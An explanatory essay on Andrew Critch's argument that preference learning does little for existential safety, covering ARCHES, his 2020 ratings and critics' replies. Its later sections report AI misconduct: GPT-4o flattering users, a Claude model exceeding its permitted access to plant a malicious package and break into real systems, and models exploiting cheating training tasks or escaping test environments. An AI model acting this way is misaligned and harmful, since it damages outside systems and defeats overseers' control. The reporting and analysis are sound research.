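# Andrew Critch's critique of preference learning as a route to existential safety

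## Preference learning in the ARCHES report of 2020

Preference learning is a family of methods that use people's choices, comparisons or corrections to infer what they want, in a form that can guide an AI system. Companies use it to train chatbots to give answers that people like. Some researchers have also hoped that it would make powerful AI safer, since a system that understands well what people want seems less likely to do something terrible on their behalf.

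In 2020 Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI, argued that preference learning does little for existential safety, the goal of preventing AI from posing risks as grave as human extinction. In his view, it helps one person delegate to one AI system, but the larger dangers lie elsewhere. That November he scored its value for existential safety at 1 out of 10. The framework behind the score had appeared a few months earlier and was much less harsh. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examined how each of 29 technical research directions might reduce the risk of extinction, and how each might backfire.

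Critch was then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger was at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. According to his profile on the online forum LessWrong, Critch wrote his doctorate on algebraic geometry applied to machine learning and once traded stocks by algorithm. He and Krueger wrote for AI researchers who already had some interest in extinction risk. They said they were not trying to show that AI is likely to kill everyone, and declined to rank the 29 research directions. They focused on extinction rather than catastrophe in general because extinction is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees it would be bad.

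### How preference learning works

Goals are hard to write down. A cleaning robot that earns points for picking up dirt can spill the dirt and pick it up again. Critch and Krueger also cite a program that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to drive in circles collecting points. Preference learning replaces the hand-written score with one the machine learns from people.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran the process as a loop:

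1. The AI system acts in a video game or a simulated robot body. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one.
2. A neural network called a reward model learns to give higher scores to the clips that people pick.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which works by trial and error, adjusts the system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to earn more of the predicted reward. The new policy produces new clips, and the loop goes round again.

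In the 2017 paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", contractors typically needed three to five seconds to compare two clips of behavior. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious scoring rule.

A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects scores to choices. Write r(A) for the score of output A and r(B) for the score of output B. Then:

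P(the person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If options A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either. If A's score is higher by 1, it predicts that the person will choose A about 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a lead of 2 and 95% for a lead of 3. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the curve from a simple model in which a person perceives each option's worth with some random noise and chooses whichever looks better at that moment.

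For each comparison, training penalises the reward model by minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. When A scores 1 point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. The algorithm adjusts the scores to make the total penalty over all comparisons as small as it can. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so their version never gives either choice a probability above 95%, however large the lead.

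The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of them. Comparisons can therefore show that one output is better than another without showing that either is acceptable. The r in the formula also describes a single decision maker with one consistent set of preferences, and cannot separately represent a second person who disagrees.

The method used for the backflip was later applied to chatbots. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard version: developers teach a language model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to people's comparisons of its answers, and then train the language model against the reward model. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts in the second step and about 31,000 in the third. The reward model only approximates human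 judgement, so optimising too hard against it produces bad answers that score well. Developers therefore penalise the language model for drifting too far from the model they started with. By 2026 preference learning was one of several parts of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

### Prepotence and delegation

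Critch and Krueger wanted a concept of dangerous AI that did not depend on human-level or superhuman intelligence. They call an AI technology prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity already has, through farming and industry among other things, and if no group of humans could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. Scientific and engineering ability, fast self-replication, or skill at manipulating people could each make a system prepotent. Critch and Krueger point out that a virus can destroy a large organism without being more intelligent than it.

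ARCHES argues that prepotent AI would cause human extinction by default, though not inevitably. People need a narrow range of temperatures, a particular mix of gases to breathe, water and complicated food, whereas machines already work in space and on Mars. Most ways of transforming the planet would leave it unable to meet human needs. ARCHES calls a prepotent system "misaligned" only in the sense that it makes the Earth unsurvivable for humans. This differs from Critch's narrower sense of alignment, which is getting an AI system to try to do, or succeed in doing, what a person or institution wants. A system could do exactly what its owner wanted and still be misaligned in the ARCHES sense if the owner did not care what happened to everybody else.

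They describe the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, partly to avoid assuming that a system has a point of view of its own. The person or organisation that delegates is the principal ("stakeholder" in their text). They sort cases by number, principals first:

- single/single: one principal delegates to one AI system, as when a person uses an assistant;
- single/multi: one principal delegates to several systems;
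- multi/single: several principals, such as the members of a committee, delegate to one system;
- multi/multi: several principals delegate to several systems.

An institution can count as a single principal if it is organised well enough for a system to treat it as one person. ARCHES acknowledges that it is an open question when institutions meet this condition.

Successful delegation also requires three human capacities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey to the system what it should do. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of the situation when comprehension and instruction fail, for instance by shutting the system down. Preference learning, Direction 6 of the 29 research directions, falls under instruction in the single/single case.

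### Direction 6

To motivate Direction 6, Critch and Krueger imagine a chief executive who asks an employee to help raise profits. She does not want him to have her fired and replaced by somebody more effective, or to hack a competitor's bank account. She could never list everything she does not want, so he has to work it out from context.

An AI system would need both obedience and judgement. ARCHES borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent factory manager is told to make as many paperclips as possible this year. Taken literally, the order could result in a sphere of paperclips two light-years across. But a system that makes no paperclips will soon be replaced by one that does. In support of preference learning, ARCHES argues that without a way to balance obedience and judgement, people may be unable to make their preferences govern highly advanced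 AI, which would put the existence of human society at risk.

Besides comparisons between clips, Direction 6 covers inferring a person's goals from their actions, and settings in which a person and a machine work together while both know that the machine is trying to learn the person's goal. More sophisticated inference does not always help. In experiments by Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan that Critch and Krueger cite, robots that took human behaviour literally did better than robots that interpreted it as deliberate teaching, even when the humans were trying to teach.

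Critch and Krueger also doubt that existing methods can capture preferences in enough detail to direct a prepotent system safely. One reason is that people make mistakes, and a naive method records a mistake as something the person wanted. They conclude that preference learning research may have to concentrate on approaches that could scale to much more advanced systems if it is to contribute to existential safety. Using preference learning to improve film recommendations, for example, would probably not contribute.

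ARCHES singles out exploitation as a side effect of preference learning. A precise model of what people want could help an AI system or an institution satisfy their short-term wishes, win their trust and then use that trust in ways they come to regret. As a safeguard, the report suggests deploying preference learning only as part of a method that also makes the system act on the preferences it has learned.

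### Why one principal and one system do not stay that way

Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis holds that soon after one principal can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, incentives will favour more principals, more systems or both. If a company builds a powerful system that does exactly what the company wants, outsiders will try to own it or share control of it because of what it can do. The creators may also fall out over how to use it, especially if they never quite expected to succeed and so never settled the question. Either way, the system then has several principals. The number of systems also grows, because the creators can earn money by selling copies, and rival research groups that see what the system can do have good reason to build their own.

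The thesis's claim about rivals looks right so far. Lambert recounts that open projects such as Alpaca and Vicuna tried to reproduce ChatGPT's behaviour at low cost, and that preference learning spread to Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama and NVIDIA's Nemotron models. This supports the incentives the thesis describes, but none of those early chatbots was close to prepotent, so it remains unclear how the same incentives would operate with a system that governments regarded as decisive.

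Critch and Krueger give two views on whether multiplicity is a problem. On the optimistic view, good single/single methods are enough, because people and institutions will coordinate by ordinary political means. For example, the Montreal Protocol banned ozone-damaging chemicals 14 years after scientists discovered the harm, and the Internet Engineering Task Force governs internet standards by rough consensus, with no formal hierarchy.

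On the pessimistic view, capability grows faster than coordination. In the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, trading algorithms belonging to competing firms interacted in ways nobody had planned. In the First World War, generals had machine guns and mustard gas before they had tactics suited to them. Critch and Krueger add a thought experiment in which, ten years from now, half of humanity can suddenly think a thousand times faster. This might speed up science, but it might also speed up pollution or attempts to seize power.

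Of these four historical cases, the flash crash is the closest to the worry about preference learning, since the trouble came from the interaction of systems that served different owners. But four cases cannot settle how often coordination fails, and ARCHES makes no forecast. It makes the value judgement that it is wise to think in technical detail about multi/multi delegation, and about possible solutions, before the world becomes unstable enough to need them. Even an optimist could accept that as a precaution that takes little effort, but it does not yet establish how much effort to take away from single/single work.

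### Which risks preference learning could reduce

Critch and Krueger divide the routes to extinction into two tiers. Types 1a to 1e are ways a misaligned prepotent system could come into use. Types 2a to 2d are social conditions that make those events more likely. Critch and Krueger connect only some of these types to preference learning, or to single/single methods as a group. The other entries in the table are inferences from the types' definitions.

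| Risk type | What goes wrong | Effect of better preference learning | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Uncoordinated development | The danger arises from several groups' work, with no one team responsible | Little | Inference |
| 1b. Unrecognised prepotence | Developers do not realise that a system is, or will become, unstoppable | Indirect: the surprise might be survivable, but would still be a surprise | Inference |
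| 1c. Unrecognised misalignment | Developers wrongly believe that humanity can survive the system | Direct help, with a risk of false confidence | Critch and Krueger |
| 1d. Involuntary deployment | A system gets out by accident, by theft or by its own efforts | Some help against a system's own efforts, none against thieves | Inference |
| 1e. Voluntary deployment | Indifferent, malicious or confused people release it | None, and possibly harm | Inference |
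| 2a. Unsafe races | Competing teams cut back on safety | Could make matters worse | Critch and Krueger |
| 2b. Economic displacement | Machine-run firms leave humans with no bargaining power | Little | Inference |
| 2c. Enfeeblement | People lose abilities by relying on AI | Could make matters worse | Critch and Krueger |
| 2d. Impaired discussion | Researchers and the public cannot talk sensibly about the risk | None | Inference |

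Critch and Krueger place the main benefit of preference learning in Type 1c. This category is narrow because they sort the first tier with a decision tree, so a case reaches 1c only after 1a and 1b have been ruled out. It covers a single team that knows or suspects it is building something unstoppable, means well, and is mistaken about whether humanity will survive it. Better knowledge of human preferences would help that team, but it could also hurt, because a method that works on ordinary systems may give false assurance about prepotent ones. Critch and Krueger list this risk among the general side effects of single/single research.

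Preference learning can contribute to races by making teams more confident in their systems. A team that believes its system will follow instructions has less reason to hold back from deploying it, and its competitors can reason the same way.

Direction 6 is least relevant to economic displacement. Critch and Krueger imagine autonomous corporations that take over finance and manufacturing, then mining and forestry, until the machine economy can grow without humans. People would then have nothing to trade for their own survival, though no single decision maker would have chosen this result. This could happen even if each corporation's software had learned its founder's preferences very well. Preference learning would help only if those preferences included restraint on behalf of everyone else, and if restrained firms could survive competition from unrestrained ones. A similar limit applies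 to type 1a, where one group's system becomes prepotent by adopting an algorithm that another group has published. A system that understood its developers' wishes well might not adopt the algorithm, but preference learning doesn't ensure that every group builds such a system.

### Preference learning as a first step

Despite these limits, ARCHES still sees a need for single/single research. It calls alignment "the first and simplest prerequisite" for safely bringing highly intelligent AI systems into society, and says more complicated arrangements are very unlikely to go well without it. Discoveries about one person and one system should also, according to ARCHES, help research on the other three cases. For example, a system that serves a committee may need a model of what each member wants.

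ARCHES separates the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. A breakthrough in single/single delegation can advance multi/multi research and still do harm if companies release products built on it before that research is ready. Several systems would then serve several principals at once, interacting in ways nobody had designed for. Society usually learns from premature releases by living through the errors, which is impossible if the error causes extinction. The timing of research therefore matters a great deal in ARCHES, and a reader could conclude that more preference learning is desirable, provided that multi/multi research keeps pace.

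In its notes to a podcast interview with Critch about ARCHES, the Future of Life Institute reports that he sees the most likely source of existential risk as externalities, or costs that fall on outsiders, from many AI systems and their principals competing where commercial incentives do not cover safety.

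## Critch's low rating of preference learning in November 2020

ARCHES described 29 research directions without ranking them. A few months later, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) gave ten established areas of AI research scores out of 10. Preference learning scored 1 for helpfulness to existential safety. The only other area to score 1 was out-of-distribution robustness, which tries to keep AI systems reliable in conditions absent from their training.

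| Research area | Simplest case it applies to | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | single/single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Human-robot interaction | single/single | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | single/single | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | multi/single | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
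| Accountability | multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch rated an area's helpfulness by asking what products and services further work would probably produce, and whether these would make extinction less likely. He assumed that anyone could use the results, so a researcher's good intentions do not raise the score. Educational value is how much a researcher worried about extinction would learn from the area. He scored neglect by comparing an area's technical progress with the progress he thought necessary, so the 0 for 2030 means he expected preference learning to have made about as much progress as it needed by then.

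He called the scores "entirely subjective" and wrote them with almost no deference to other researchers. No formula connects them to his arguments, so the difference between a 6 and a 7 matters little, but the gap between a 1 and an 8 needs explaining. The 1 for preference learning reflects the effect Critch expected from further research, given how people are likely to use it, and not a belief that the world could do without preference learning. He thought that machines may need to understand human preferences, including the preference to go on existing, in order to respect them.

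### Why interpretability scored 8

Preference learning shares its single/single label with interpretability research, which tries to make an AI system's reasoning understandable to people, and human-robot interaction, which studies how people and machines work together. Critch rated both of those fields higher, so serving one principal cannot by itself explain preference learning's rating of 1.

Critch rated preference learning below interpretability and human-robot interaction mostly because a better model of what a customer wants offers outsiders much less. He expected interpretability to help developers judge their own systems and outsiders hold developers to account. He thought its most important use might be to let rival companies and countries see enough of each other's systems to cooperate and sign treaties. He valued human-robot interaction largely because it would make researchers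 think more often about real people and their vulnerabilities.

Critch also expected companies to use interpretability to speed up product development, and said he might become less keen on it if commercial and military work came to dominate the field. So speeding up AI does not automatically give an area a low score. That effect has to outweigh the area's other contributions, and Critch did not estimate the size of either.

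The scores also depend on how Critch divided the fields. ARCHES had placed Milli and Dragan's robot experiments under preference learning, along with research on machines that learn a person's goal while working with them. In the post, Critch lists both as examples of human-robot interaction, which he gives a 6. His score of 1 for preference learning therefore applies to a narrower field than Direction 6 in ARCHES, one that consists mainly of work on learning reward functions.

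### From consumer products to treaties

Critch expected people to use preference learning mostly to model consumers just well enough to sell them things. He thought it would help companies make products that people want to use and advertisements that they want to click on. The advertising industry has always needed such models, so he thought the field was unlikely to run short of support.

Critch accepted that preference learning helps alignment, which he defined narrowly as serving a particular person or institution. But he regarded existential safety as a different goal, and said that about half his motivation for writing the post was concern that alignment progress would not be enough to achieve it.

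Critch considered two ways alignment might still help. Some researchers treat the alignment of one system with one person as a model for aligning the effects of all AI with human survival. Critch objected that this leaves out the interactions among many people and systems, where he expected the most difficult risks to arise. Other researchers hope to use aligned systems to govern powerful AI directly. Critch thought this came close to taking over the world to make it safer, and he did not want to encourage lots of people to try. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiment that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, told Critch that this comparison was "a bit of a leap". Aligned AI could, for example, help people negotiate and draft agreements without anyone taking over the world.

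In the last step of his argument, Critch wrote that progress in alignment makes companies release powerful systems sooner, which leaves society less time to agree on treaties governing them. He therefore considered the research potentially harmful as well as unhelpful. ARCHES had treated early deployment as a risk that could follow a research breakthrough, but the post treats it as the expected result of the research, which accounts for much of the post's harsher tone.

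Critch compared his worry with one from 2011, when he concluded, after reflecting on a presentation by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that deep learning would take off and create a need for alignment research. He now expected preference learning and alignment to take off in the 2020s and 2030s and create a need for work on what he called "AI civility", which many alignment researchers would think premature.

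### Governance demands

Critch thought technical researchers could do more good by preparing for governance demands. These are social or political pressures for AI to produce or avoid some effect on society, such as a demand that AI be fair or not cause human extinction. He cited Twitter's civic integrity policy as an example, which he saw as a response to pressure from the company's employees and the public.

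Research matters here because lawmakers rarely require what looks impossible. Companies can easily dismiss a demand as unrealistic if it depends on a method that is ten years of research away, but less easily if the method already exists or is a year away. Researchers can therefore make a demand more legitimate before anybody writes the law, by anticipating it and starting to publish solutions. Critch added that they should not exaggerate how complete their solutions are.

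Some governance demands need no new technology. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment maker, told Critch that regulators already require such companies to document their development process, can audit the records, and can keep a product off the market. Regulators could treat AI companies the same way. Daniel Filan, another commenter, worried that many governance demands are unjust or useless, for instance when established companies capture their regulator and use it to keep out competitors. Critch agreed that researchers should promote only legitimate demands.

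Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, challenged the score of 1 more directly. He told Critch that preference learning, or something very close to it, is one of the best ways to meet governance demands. He argued that most demands will use words, such as "fair", that no programmer can turn directly into code. Developers can collect examples of fair and unfair behaviour, turn people's judgements into a training signal, and use robustness research to make the behaviour hold up in new situations. Shah expected this to work within a decade for some demands, such as that language systems almost never trick people into thinking they are human. He thought that four of the six papers Critch had listed under preference learning, including the backflip paper, clearly addressed this problem.

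Critch did not reply to Shah's comment, which is awkward for him because it starts from his own goal. A partial test came two years later, when *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, the OpenAI model it was built from. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on one standard test, and produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful. It did no better on two tests of social bias. Training signals from people can thus help meet some fuzzy demands, but success with one does not guarantee success with another. They are also better suited to demands about a system's behavior than to demands about a whole industry, such as that machine-run firms should not push humans out of the economy.

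### A missing route to safety

Christiano and Filan both thought that Critch had left out the most obvious way alignment could prevent extinction. AI systems may come to pursue things that nobody wants, not even their developers, and the result could be terrible if those systems are much more competent than humans. Developers are less likely to build such a system if they can control what their systems try to do. Filan drew on arguments that goals are hard to specify and hard to instil through training, and concluded that anyone who accepts these arguments should regard alignment as necessary, though not sufficient, for existential safety.

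ARCHES had already counted this as the main benefit of preference learning in its discussion of unrecognised misalignment. Critch did not answer Filan on this point. He told Christiano that he put the largest share of his probability of existential failure on problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. Even if he is right, the remaining share could be large enough to justify a good deal of alignment research.

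Critch's score of 1 is easier to defend if companies will solve the remaining problem for their own reasons. Shah agreed that their incentives are strong, but still put the risk of an existentially bad failure at 10% if nobody worked on the problem out of concern for the long-term future. He was also more optimistic than Critch about how well ordinary governance would handle AI. People who agree about commercial incentives can therefore still give different scores if they disagree about which risk is bigger.

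A commenter called Nisan said they would accept Critch's argument if AI products that pass a company's internal review, and do not immediately provoke lawsuits, were aligned well enough not to end the world. Nisan doubted that they would be, and suggested that better alignment methods might legitimise a demand that companies not release products that do what nobody wants. That is the kind of governance demand Critch hoped to support.

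### Safer products or earlier ones

Christiano also questioned Critch's claim that robustness research speeds up deployment. Critch had made the same objection to preference learning.

Suppose a company releases an AI system once its reliability and speed add up to 10. It might release one with a reliability of 4 and a speed of 6. If research raises reliability to 6, the company can release the system at a speed of only 4, so customers get a slower but more reliable system. Christiano thought companies weigh several qualities in roughly this way. Critch replied that reliability matters so much that it is almost the only factor. On his view, the company waits until reliability reaches, say, 6, so research leads to an earlier release but not a more reliable system.

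In both models, research can bring the release forward, but the models differ in whether the released product is safer. That also depends on where the company sets its threshold for release, since a system can be reliable enough to sell long before it is reliable enough to trust with anything that could cause extinction.

David Krueger, Critch's co-author on ARCHES, describes that gap as a "ditch of danger" in a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system. A somewhat better one does many useful things, so the incentive to deploy it is huge, even though nobody yet understands it well enough to trust it. The developer may deploy it anyway, because the developer gets the profits while everyone bears the risk of extinction. This supports Critch's worry about partial progress, but it also implies that further progress becomes more valuable once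 companies have deployed such systems, because those systems still need to become trustworthy.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, reached a conclusion close to Critch's with a different argument. He argued that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities, and that people can easily use methods for building safe systems to build less safe ones. He mainly feared that superhuman AI would make terrible weapons easy to invent, whether or not any particular system obeyed its owner.

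### The record since 2022

Preference learning did take off commercially. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), InstructGPT was the first model in which the company applied its alignment research to its product, and it became the default for customers who paid to build on OpenAI's technology. People preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues found that when both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT's outputs 85% of the time. The extra training used less than 2% of the computing power and data used to train GPT-3.

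Critch expected preference learning to be a cheap way to make AI much more useful. OpenAI observed that developers are less likely to adopt alignment methods that make models worse at tasks people care about, so commercial pressure favours the parts of alignment that help to sell products. But OpenAI was already offering GPT-3 to customers despite its false and toxic outputs, and had not waited for it to reach a fixed level of reliability. In this case preference learning improved a product that was already on the market, which fits Christiano's account better than Critch's.

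In 2023 Christiano guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He thought that training models to imitate good answers would have worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted human feedback anyway once it mattered commercially. He guessed that the release of ChatGPT had sped up AI by one to four weeks. One critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, attributing most of ChatGPT's success to human feedback and blaming the release for a race between Google and Microsoft.

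These are only guesses, and Christiano was judging his own work. Still, even 16 weeks is short compared with the time a treaty can take. Countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol more than a decade after scientists first warned that certain chemicals could damage the ozone layer. Many such accelerations could together leave much less time for treaties. But if each contribution takes away only days or weeks, a fairly modest gain in safety could outweigh that loss.

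In April 2025 OpenAI found that learning more about what users like can make a product worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have stopped the launch. It released the update and began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

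This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reliability dominates release decisions, since user approval outweighed doubts about the model's behaviour. It fits Critch's prediction that companies would use preference learning to please consumers, and the warning in ARCHES about systems that satisfy short-term wishes. OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly and has since promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when trial results look good. However, users could see this mistake and the company could reverse it.

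The best evidence on Nisan's test comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. It examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open by mistake. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with altered evidence, the model backed down only if the proof was unambiguous.

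Nobody at Anthropic wanted this attack, so it is a small example of the danger that Christiano and Filan thought Critch had overlooked. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, which supports Nisan's doubts about internal review. However, Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and the models were running without the safeguards that protect its products. Newer models also did better in a simulated version of one exercise, where Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

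The way companies now train their models may be part of the cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. Some of these tasks rewarded cheating. Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them as faulty. It later deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks, and in simulations that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic suspects that similar flaws contributed to the real incidents, though it does not think they were the only cause.

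More comparisons between chatbot answers would not obviously have fixed those tasks, so Critch could say that preference learning, narrowly defined, was not what was missing. But he had extended his verdict to alignment research in general, and in 2026 a leading company was still struggling to get its training signals right, despite strong commercial reasons to do so. His concern about time has held up better. In the same post, Anthropic called for the industry to adopt a verifiable way of coordinating the pace of AI development "as soon as possible", when it was already selling the systems whose development it wanted to coordinate.

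## Whether AI systems that each serve their user can still cause a catastrophe

Critch and his critics disagree most about whether many AI systems, each aligned with its own user, can together produce an outcome that no user wants. If they can, better preference learning might not reduce the worst risks. If they mostly cannot, a disaster involving many systems would usually mean that some of them were badly aligned, and Critch's score of 1 out of 10 for preference learning looks much too low.

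An invented example shows how such an outcome could arise. Ten people each have an AI system. Each system can take an action that gives its own user 3 points but takes 1 point from each of the ten users, including its own. Acting therefore leaves a system's user 2 points better off, whatever the other nine systems do. All ten systems act, and every user ends up with 3 − 10 = −7 points, instead of the 0 they would have had if none had acted.

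No system in the example has misunderstood its user. Better preference learning might even do harm, since a system that used to miss some chances to act would now take them all. It would help if the users cared about each other and the systems learned this. The other nine users lose 9 in total from each action, so a user who weighs other people's losses at more than 2/9 (about 22%) of their own would want the system not to act.

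Selfish users would need a binding agreement. A promise would fail because each user still gains 2 by breaking it, but a penalty of more than 2 for each action would keep everyone at 0. An agreement among only some users is unstable because each member would do better by leaving. If four users bind themselves and six do not, the four get −6 each, slightly better than −7, while the six outsiders get −3 each.

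Fishing fleets can empty a sea in the same way without any AI, and people sometimes manage to agree on limits. AI could make such agreements harder to reach by increasing the amount and speed of activity, or easier by giving people better advisers and negotiators.

### A million operations

In his November 2020 post, Critch also made an argument from scale. Suppose an operation involving AI happens a million times, such as a person handing a task to an AI system or two systems interacting in a way that affects outsiders. Being just 55% sure that none of these operations leads to extinction requires being about 99.99994% sure of each, because 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55. At 99.99% per operation, the chance of avoiding extinction is practically zero.

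The same reasoning applies to harms that add up, such as pollution. If society can tolerate 100 units of damage from a million operations, each can cause at most 0.0001 units on average. (Critch's post gives a tenth of that, apparently by mistake.) Nobody would notice damage that small when checking a single system.

The 55% calculation multiplies the risks as if the operations were independent, but copies of one AI model share the same flaws. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model has a fatal flaw, and that every copy has the flaw if one does. The chance of getting through a million operations is then 99.99%, but a failure would affect every copy at once. It might also be hard to spot. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that when similar AI agents check each other's work, a shared error can look like agreement.

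Critch's arithmetic is a poor guide to the actual size of the risk, because most operations could not kill everyone however badly they went. It does show why being right nearly all the time may not be enough. But better alignment is one way to make each operation safer, so the arithmetic is a reason to do alignment research as well as research on how systems interact.

### Firms, markets and democracies

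Christiano, commenting on the November 2020 post, described two ways society might get from aligning one AI system with one person to managing many systems and many people. Firms and governments could use the same alignment methods as individuals and operate much as before, with AI doing the work. AI systems could also represent individual people in markets and democracies.

On this view, many social failures would result from poor single/single alignment. Critch feared, for instance, that society would become too complicated for people to follow. Christiano answered that people would then need AI systems that could understand society and act in it on their behalf, which is a single/single problem. He also thought improving institutions directly was very important, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it.

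Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency would not automatically make society healthier, and might hasten its destruction. In the ten-user example, more capable systems would raise the stakes without changing anyone's incentives. Critch wanted developers to design systems from the start to fit into society. Such systems would be transparent, and outsiders could see that they were beneficial and fair. If systems lacked those features, he expected people to fight over what the systems were doing. He thought this approach was necessary to reduce existential risk to "tolerable levels like <3% or <1%".

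Transparency would help the ten users, since they cannot penalise an action they cannot see. But they would still have to agree on the penalty, and Christiano's aligned advisers might help with that.

### The production web

Christiano had asked which of these risks technical research could address. Critch first set out to show that the risks were real. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, told several stories in which humanity dies out without any one person, company or AI system being the cause. The main one concerns a "production web":

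1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing companies turn it into software that recommends business decisions, and managers find that it can manage their staff directly.
2. The software spreads through nearly every industry. Companies that automate less fall behind.
3. The most automated companies negotiate fastest and begin trading with each other. Between them they cover materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, so they can keep going without anyone else. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of them, who receive generous retirement packages.
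4. People enjoy a flood of cheap goods. The companies abandon human-run banks as too slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. It is hard to prove harm in court, because competition law asks whether consumers are better off.
5. People finally realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then they depend on the companies' facilities, which are also well defended. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

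Critch then changes the details, but every version ends the same way. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules grow quickly, and stricter countries have to loosen theirs or lose influence.

He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, because it stays on course regardless of which agents carry it out. A group of friends walking to a restaurant is one example. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. It may be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one person out of it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch develop the concept, explained that roles and market structure account for such outcomes better than the choices of particular firms do.

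Critch thinks that fixing single agents would not stop the production web, because a company that slows down to protect people loses business to faster competitors. He draws a similar lesson from a "flash war", in which two countries promise to annihilate each other if attacked and a faulty detection system sets off the war. A better detector would make the war less likely, but the mutual threat is also part of the cause.

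One remedy would be to work on individual agents, giving each one strong preferences against human extinction. Another would be to reduce competitive pressure. Critch called both kinds of remedy "valuable, complementary, and arguably necessary", which is much milder than his verdict on preference learning four months earlier.

### Are the companies in the story aligned?

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, objected that the management software in the story does not do what its owners want, so the story describes an ordinary alignment failure. Christiano made the same objection, since shareholders want to receive their profits and stay alive. He asked why aligned automated chief executives would not explain the danger to their boards, and why they would secure electricity for factories but not food and oxygen for their owners.

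Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. He imagined a company whose board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct the system's course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to carry on without meeting, even after it warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. Every board would like all the others to stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. Christiano replied that a system that keeps its owners content while drifting from what they really want is a central example of misalignment.

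Their disagreement was partly about a word, but it matters for research. If alignment methods were good enough to make the meetings unnecessary, boards would no longer have to choose between speed and control. Critch expected large technology companies to work hard on such methods anyway, and thought an additional researcher could do more good by studying how companies and countries might reach agreements.

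They also disagreed about how much it costs to keep caring about people in a competitive economy. Christiano thought it would cost very little. He estimated that if the average owner reinvested 99% of their income, an owner who reinvested 95% and spent the rest on human welfare would lose about half their share by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. Simple compounding gives a loss nearer a third, which makes his case stronger.

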